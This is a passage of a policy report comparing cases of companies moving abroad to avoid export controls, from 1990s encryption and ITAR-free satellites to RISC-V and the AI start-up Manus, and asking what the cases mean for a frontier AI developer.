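OpenAI got part of what it wanted. Altman had worried that the EU would classify OpenAI's models as high-risk, and the final act does not do so automatically. But Time found that OpenAI had been lobbying officials on this point since 2022, well before the threat. Late in the negotiations, the main pressure for lighter rules came from France, Germany and Italy. France and Germany wanted to protect their own developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The threat probably mattered less than either OpenAI's lobbying or the pressure from these governments.

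In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California as a last resort. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could oppose this because a charity controlled the business. OpenAI denied that it planned to leave. Moving might not have solved the problem, since Bonta was responsible for charitable assets already in California.

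Bonta and the Delaware attorney general let the restructuring go ahead in October, with conditions on safety and the charity's control. Bonta also announced that OpenAI had committed to staying in California. Altman said the company had told Bonta it would not threaten to leave. Whether or not the reported discussions influenced the negotiations, California got a promise similar to the one U.S. Steel had made to the federal government a few months earlier.

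Both episodes are poor guides to a dispute over export controls. OpenAI could have left California for Texas without an export licence, and the EU had no reason to stop an American company from closing its European service. A developer that threatened to leave the United States would be warning the one government that could stop it, and BIS could restrict exports of its weights by letter the same day. A threat to build its next data centre abroad would be more believable, because the developer could carry it out without moving anything it already had.

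## Companies and projects that moved to avoid export controls

OpenAI carried out neither threat, but other companies and projects have gone abroad because of export controls. American software companies had encryption written overseas in the 1990s, European manufacturers removed American parts from their satellites in the 2000s, and a chip-design foundation moved to Switzerland in 2020. More recently, the AI start-up Manus left Beijing for Singapore, where several larger Chinese companies already had subsidiaries that could buy American AI.

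### Encryption written abroad

Until the end of 1996, US law treated most encryption software as a munition, so a company needed a State Department licence to export it. The department readily approved only weak versions, usually with 40-bit keys. A key is the secret number that unlocks an encrypted message, and a 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez took eight days to find the key to a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser by trying these values on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. Netscape's US version used 128-bit keys, which have about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible values.

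Foreign banks and online shops wanted stronger encryption than American companies could sell them from the United States, but a programmer in another country could write an equivalent from published descriptions of the mathematics. Eric Young and Tim Hudson did this in Australia in 1995 and gave away their software, SSLeay. C2Net, a small company in Oakland, California, was able to sell a web server with full-strength encryption worldwide by having the encryption written overseas. Its foreign customers had to get their copies from outside the United States, because a copy that entered the country couldn't leave again without a licence.

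In December 1996 the Clinton administration moved most encryption to the Commerce Department's control list. A new rule also required US persons to get a licence before giving foreigners technical assistance meant to help them develop encryption abroad, if that encryption would have needed a licence as an American product. American companies could still buy foreign encryption, and teaching cryptography or discussing it at a standards meeting did not by itself count as technical assistance.

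Sun Microsystems, a Californian computer maker, tested this distinction in 1997. It announced that it would sell 128-bit software from Elvis+, a Russian company of which it owned 10%, and said the Russian engineers had worked only from published specifications. The Commerce Department opened an inquiry into whether Sun had helped them, and Sun delayed the launch. RSA Data Security, another Californian company, had less trouble in January 1999, when it opened an Australian subsidiary and hired Young and Hudson, who already knew how to write the software.

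The source code of the email encryption program PGP left the United States in printed books. U.S. export regulations controlled encryption source code in electronic form, even after publication, but they didn't control printed books. In 1997 the program's American owner published the code as a set of books, and volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages to reconstruct it. The next year Network Associates, which had bought the program, began selling abroad a full-strength version that a Swiss company had built from the printed code.

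By June 1999 a survey led by Lance Hoffman of George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of them with strong encryption. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export ordinary commercial encryption of any strength to almost every country after one technical review. Foreign products had weakened the case for the controls, since a customer who was denied an American product could buy a similar one from Australia or Germany. Other reasons for the change were that software companies had lobbied for years, a majority of the House had co-sponsored a bill to relax the controls, and some judges had begun to treat source code as speech.

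Working abroad therefore succeeded for these companies, which sold strong encryption overseas several years before the law allowed them to export it. A frontier AI developer would find this much harder, because training a frontier model takes a large team, unpublished methods and an enormous number of controlled chips, while a few good programmers could write SSLeay on ordinary computers. The rule on technical assistance is a closer parallel. A similar rule for AI would stop a developer's American staff from helping its London laboratory, even if the laboratory received no American code.

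### European satellites without American parts

A satellite manufacturer has to buy thousands of physical parts, so it can't recreate its product from public descriptions. From March 1999 the State Department licensed communications satellites under its arms rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Congress had ordered the change after accusations that American satellite companies had helped Chinese engineers understand why their rockets failed.

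Unlike the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), ITAR has no de minimis limit. If a French company put one controlled American component worth $1,000 into a $200 million satellite, it needed American permission to send the satellite to China for launch. In practice, the US government no longer gave that permission.

The French company Alcatel Space, later part of Thales Alenia Space, designed a version of its Spacebus satellite without any components controlled by ITAR. This "ITAR-free" satellite could still contain American parts that ITAR didn't cover. Chinese rockets, which were cheaper than Western ones, launched several of these satellites between 2005 and 2012, including Chinasat 6B in 2007. From 2004, the European Space Agency and national space agencies paid European companies to develop substitutes for American components.

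Thales Alenia depended on its suppliers to classify their parts correctly. In 2013 Aeroflex, a New York electronics company, agreed to pay $8 million to settle State Department charges over radiation-resistant parts and other components. Aeroflex had wrongly treated some of them as outside ITAR, and the department said Aeroflex's exports had ended up supporting Chinese satellites. Thales Alenia reportedly stopped offering the ITAR-free version around then. The French company had done nothing secret and had no American owner, but one supplier's mistake was enough to undermine the project.

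The controls also cost American companies sales. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents US manufacturers, put their losses at $21 billion between 1999 and 2009. It was lobbying for looser rules, so the figure may be high, but Congress accepted the basic complaint. In 2014 the government moved most commercial satellites back to the EAR. It kept the ban on sending them to China, with no de minimis exception for foreign satellites going there that contained controlled American satellite parts.

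European manufacturers thus got easier access to American parts for most customers, but not for the Chinese customers who had made the ITAR-free satellite worthwhile. An AI developer abroad would have the same difficulty getting chips, on a much larger scale. Thales Alenia needed parts for a few satellites a year and had patient government support, while a frontier developer needs hundreds of thousands of chips, nearly all of them subject to US controls.

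### RISC-V's move to Switzerland

RISC-V is an instruction set, the list of basic commands that a processor can carry out. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley began developing it in 2010 as a free alternative to the instruction sets of companies such as Arm and Intel. From 2015 a non-profit foundation in Delaware maintained it. The foundation coordinated the work of its members, who included American, European and Chinese companies, and published the instruction set for anyone to use, but it didn't make processors.

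In November 2019 Calista Redmond, the chief executive of the RISC-V Foundation, told Reuters that the foundation would move to Switzerland because some foreign members were uncomfortable that it was incorporated in the United States. The US government had put Huawei on the Entity List that May, and members feared that politics might disrupt their work too. No export control had yet restricted the foundation, and it completed the move in March 2020 without needing American permission.

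The move barely changed the standard's status under export law, because published information is outside the EAR wherever its publisher is incorporated. It had more effect on the foundation's dealings with its members, since a US sanctions order or a new Commerce Department rule could have forced a Delaware organisation to exclude Chinese companies. As a Swiss association, it can decide for itself whom to admit. However, many of its contributors are still Americans or work for American companies.

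Members of Congress later tried to restrict those contributors. In 2023 Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, proposed requiring Americans to get an export licence before working with Chinese organisations on RISC-V. Eighteen members of both parties then asked the Commerce Department what it planned to do. The department replied in 2024 that it was reviewing the risks, but no such rule appears to have followed. A licence requirement would not stop Chinese engineers from using the standard, which is public, and it would leave American companies with less influence over how the standard develops.

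The move achieved its limited aim, since American and Chinese companies have kept working on the same standard. It didn't give anyone access to chips. In January 2025, BIS put Sophgo, a Chinese designer of RISC-V processors, on the Entity List after a chip that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made for it was found in a Huawei AI product. Sophgo could still use the instruction set, but TSMC now needed a licence to make advanced chips for it.

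RISC-V is the case least like a frontier AI company, because it had almost no assets to move and gave its main product away. It is a better guide for a group that publishes its model weights and wants contributors from countries that distrust each other.

### Manus between the United States and China

Manus is a commercial AI company with proprietary technology. Its founders began developing an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research with little supervision, at a Beijing company set up in 2022. They added a Singapore company, Butterfly Effect, around 2023. According to a legal analysis published by Chambers, they released the agent in March 2025 and soon raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, a Silicon Valley investment firm.

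*China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, 2026) suggests two American rules as possible reasons for Manus's move out of Beijing. The United States largely bars its investors from China's AI sector, and the Treasury was reportedly examining Benchmark's investment in Manus. The United States also requires a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China.

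In mid-2025 Manus moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore, cut most of its Chinese staff and stopped serving customers in China. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco and annual recurring revenue of more than $100 million. On 29 December it announced that the American company Meta was buying it. The companies didn't disclose the price, but press reports put it at between $2 billion and $2.5 billion.

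China had let Manus leave but objected to its sale to Meta within ten days. On 8 January Cash and Xu reported for Reuters that the commerce ministry would investigate whether the purchase complied with Chinese law. The ministry mentioned its rules on export controls, technology exports and investment abroad. According to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal*, the Financial Times reported that officials were also asking whether Manus had needed an export licence to move its staff and technology to Singapore.

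In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from Singapore to Beijing. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that officials questioned them about investment rules and then told them they couldn't leave China. The legal status of this instruction is unclear. Chambers notes that The Wall Street Journal described it as guidance, not a formal exit ban, and that the commerce ministry said it knew nothing about the instruction. In mid-August the founders were still waiting to return.

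The NDRC's review office prohibited the purchase on 27 April and ordered the parties to undo it (Xinhua, *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal*, 2026). The office gave no reasons, and Chinese law doesn't allow an appeal. Meta said the deal had complied fully with the law.

### How China claimed authority over a Singapore company

Although the deal was formally an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one, China's Foreign Investment Law covers foreigners who invest in China "directly or indirectly", and the review rules cover purchases that give a foreigner control of a business with key technology. Control can mean a majority of the business's shares or influence over its staff or technology. The decision referred to the foreign acquisition of the "Manus project", without naming the Singapore company. Chambers infers that officials treated the product,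 the team and the earlier work in Beijing as one continuous business whose legal owner had changed.

The Beijing lawyer Zhou (2026) similarly argues in *The Meta-Manus deal* that a new parent company abroad may not remove Chinese regulators' jurisdiction, because they look at where a company developed its technology, where its data came from and who its key people are. This test is vaguer than those in US export law, under which a developer can find out fairly easily whether a chip is subject to the EAR. A founder in Beijing can't know in advance how many years or employees abroad would be enough for regulators to stop treating the business as Chinese.

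It is less certain that Manus broke any rule by moving. Zhou thinks the transfer of its algorithms raised serious concerns under the technology export rules, but according to Chambers, the security review is the only legal ground the authorities are known to have applied. The most obvious entry on China's list of restricted technology exports covers AI interfaces specially designed for Chinese and minority languages, and public information doesn't show whether Manus's technology fits it. The government could prohibit the purchase under the investment rules, so it never had to decide whether the export rules applied.

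China has since given itself a clearer power through rules on overseas investment, which its cabinet published on 1 June and which took effect a month later. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Chinese organisations need approval to export technology, services and related data that are subject to national export controls. The rules also provide a formal basis for undoing completed deals abroad, according to The Financial Express. The Thai newspaper The Nation adds that companies in sensitive industries need approval to transfer technical staff across borders. No American rule requires such approval for staff transfers. BIS can restrict what an engineer shares in London, but it can't make a company get permission to transfer the engineer there.

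Chinese officials deny that they want to keep foreign investors out. In *Despite blocking Meta's Manus deal, China says 'door open'*, Deng quotes an NDRC spokesman: "We have never required Chinese tech firms not to accept foreign investment." But Gordon cites a Bloomberg report that the government was considering requiring approval for American investment in AI companies, and had already warned the developer Moonshot AI and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Founders who expect such a rule have a reason to start their companies outside China, before there is a Chinese business for the government to protect.

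### What happened to Manus

Undoing the purchase took months because Manus's employees had already joined Meta and its investors had been paid. In June, Meta separated the two companies' data and told its staff to phase out Manus (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). Manus's founders were then trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back.

Tencent, ZhenFund, HongShan and other earlier shareholders bought Manus from Meta for $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). The company became independent again on 1 September, with its founders in charge. Tencent was expected to become the largest shareholder but not to take control.

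In August, RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that China planned to lift the travel restrictions on Manus's founders and that Xiao had told employees he expected to return to Singapore soon. *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*, in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, reported that regulators had also told Manus its operations would be unaffected once it had separated from Meta.

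In October, Manus's parent company announced it had raised more than $500 million. Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and Tencent, HongShan and ZhenFund also invested. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) cites earlier reports that annualized revenue was about $500 million and that Manus was considering a joint venture incorporated in China, which could lead to a Hong Kong listing. The listing process won't begin before 2027.

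Manus's move to Singapore therefore failed as a way to sell the company to an American buyer, but it didn't ruin the business. China reversed the sale without making Manus move its headquarters back. The joint venture might return part of the company to China, but as of October Manus had only considered it.

Commentators disagree about why the government acted. Gordon doubts that Manus was particularly strategic and thinks its obvious attempt to become Singaporean may have provoked the response. State television gave this view some support when it said the decision prohibited companies from washing off their Chinese identity before going overseas (杨, 2026, *消息称腾讯将从 Meta 手中接下股份，成为 Manus 最大股东*). Zhou gives more weight to the technology and to the buyer being one of China's main American competitors. The two explanations are compatible, and both would apply to a leading American developer that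 moved abroad after a public dispute with its government.

Like a US frontier AI developer, Manus has private technology, foreign investors and a small group of founders on whom the business depends. But it was much easier to move because it built its agent on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, so it didn't need to train a frontier model or take a data centre with it. A US frontier developer would also matter far more to the government it left. Its American executives would probably be safer from an informal travel ban, though, since US officials would need a legal basis that a court could examine.

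### The Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent

A Chinese company can also buy American technology through a foreign subsidiary without moving. In July 2026 OpenAI and Google confirmed that they supply AI services to Singapore-registered units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on a Financial Times investigation. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of companies it links to the Chinese military.

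The sales are legal. The 1260H list mainly restricts the Pentagon's own purchasing and doesn't stop American companies from selling to the companies on it. Export law doesn't ordinarily stop the sales either, because BIS has not generally treated online use of a model as an export. The Singapore units mainly avoid the developers' own geographical limits, since OpenAI and Google don't offer these services in mainland China.

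| Restriction | What it depends on | Does a Singapore unit avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Google's limits on where they sell | The customer's location | Yes, judging by the confirmed sales |
| Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers, announced in September 2025 | Who owns more than half of the customer | No |
| Licence for advanced chips | Headquarters of the ultimate parent | No |
| Entity List restrictions, if BIS listed only the parent | Which company is on the list | Usually, while the Affiliates Rule remains suspended |
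| A letter like the one to Anthropic in June | Whether the user is a foreign person | No |

Renting chips doesn't avoid restrictions based on the parent company's nationality either, because the November 2026 rule on data centres covers large rentals to companies with Chinese parents. A Chinese company's Singapore unit can therefore use a finished American model, but its chip supplier needs a licence if the unit wants to train a competing model on the chips. The unit would also lose access to the American model if the model's supplier adopted an ownership-based policy like Anthropic's.

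If Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act, BIS could write rules about the user's parent company, which might close part of this gap. Until then, whether these units can use a developer's models may depend more on the developer's sales policy than on export law.

A Singapore office gives a company little protection from a law based on ownership. TikTok, for example, set up its international headquarters there, but its parent was still ByteDance, whose main operations are in China. A 2024 US law required ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business or lose access to the US market. By January 2026, a joint venture had taken over that business, and ByteDance's share was down to 19.9%.

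### Why some moves worked

How these moves turned out depended in large part on whether what moved was already public, whether it still needed controlled parts, and what the government of the country it left could do about the move.

| Case | What moved | Controlled parts or services still needed | Government's response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Programming work based on public mathematics | None | US limits on technical help, then relaxation | Strong products on sale abroad before 2000 |
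| Satellites | Purchases of sensitive parts | None in theory, some by mistake | US penalty for a supplier, then relaxation except for China | Several Chinese launches |
| RISC-V | A foundation's place of incorporation | None for the standard, but most advanced chips need them | US review | Chinese members stayed |
| Manus | Headquarters, team and private technology | American AI models | China reversed the sale to Meta | Still in Singapore, without its American owner |
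| Singapore units | Nothing except the place of purchase | American AI models | None aimed at these purchases | Access to models but not to unlicensed chips |

The encryption companies and RISC-V benefited from relying on public knowledge, because they had nothing secret to take across a border. When the US government tried to restrict encryption, programmers abroad could start from the same papers as programmers in California. Manus had to move private technology, which gave China a reason to claim that something valuable had left. A frontier AI developer's weights and training methods are also private.

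To undo a company's move abroad, a government needs control over something the company can't do without, such as a person, a part or a customer. China got its way over Manus because it could question the founders in person and because Tencent and other investors depend on the Chinese market. A strong interest in the technology isn't enough by itself. American intelligence agencies cared deeply about foreign encryption, but the United States relaxed its export controls because it couldn't stop people in other countries from writing encryption software.

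Manus completed its move in mid-2025 without visible opposition, and the decisive response came only after an American company bought it. BIS could restrict an American developer's weights or chips without waiting for a sale.

A frontier developer that moved abroad would face the same political risk as Manus and the same dependence on parts that limited the European satellite projects. It could follow the encryption companies more closely by funding a separate foreign team that used only published research. But the team would still need controlled chips, and it could not use the private work that had put the company ahead.
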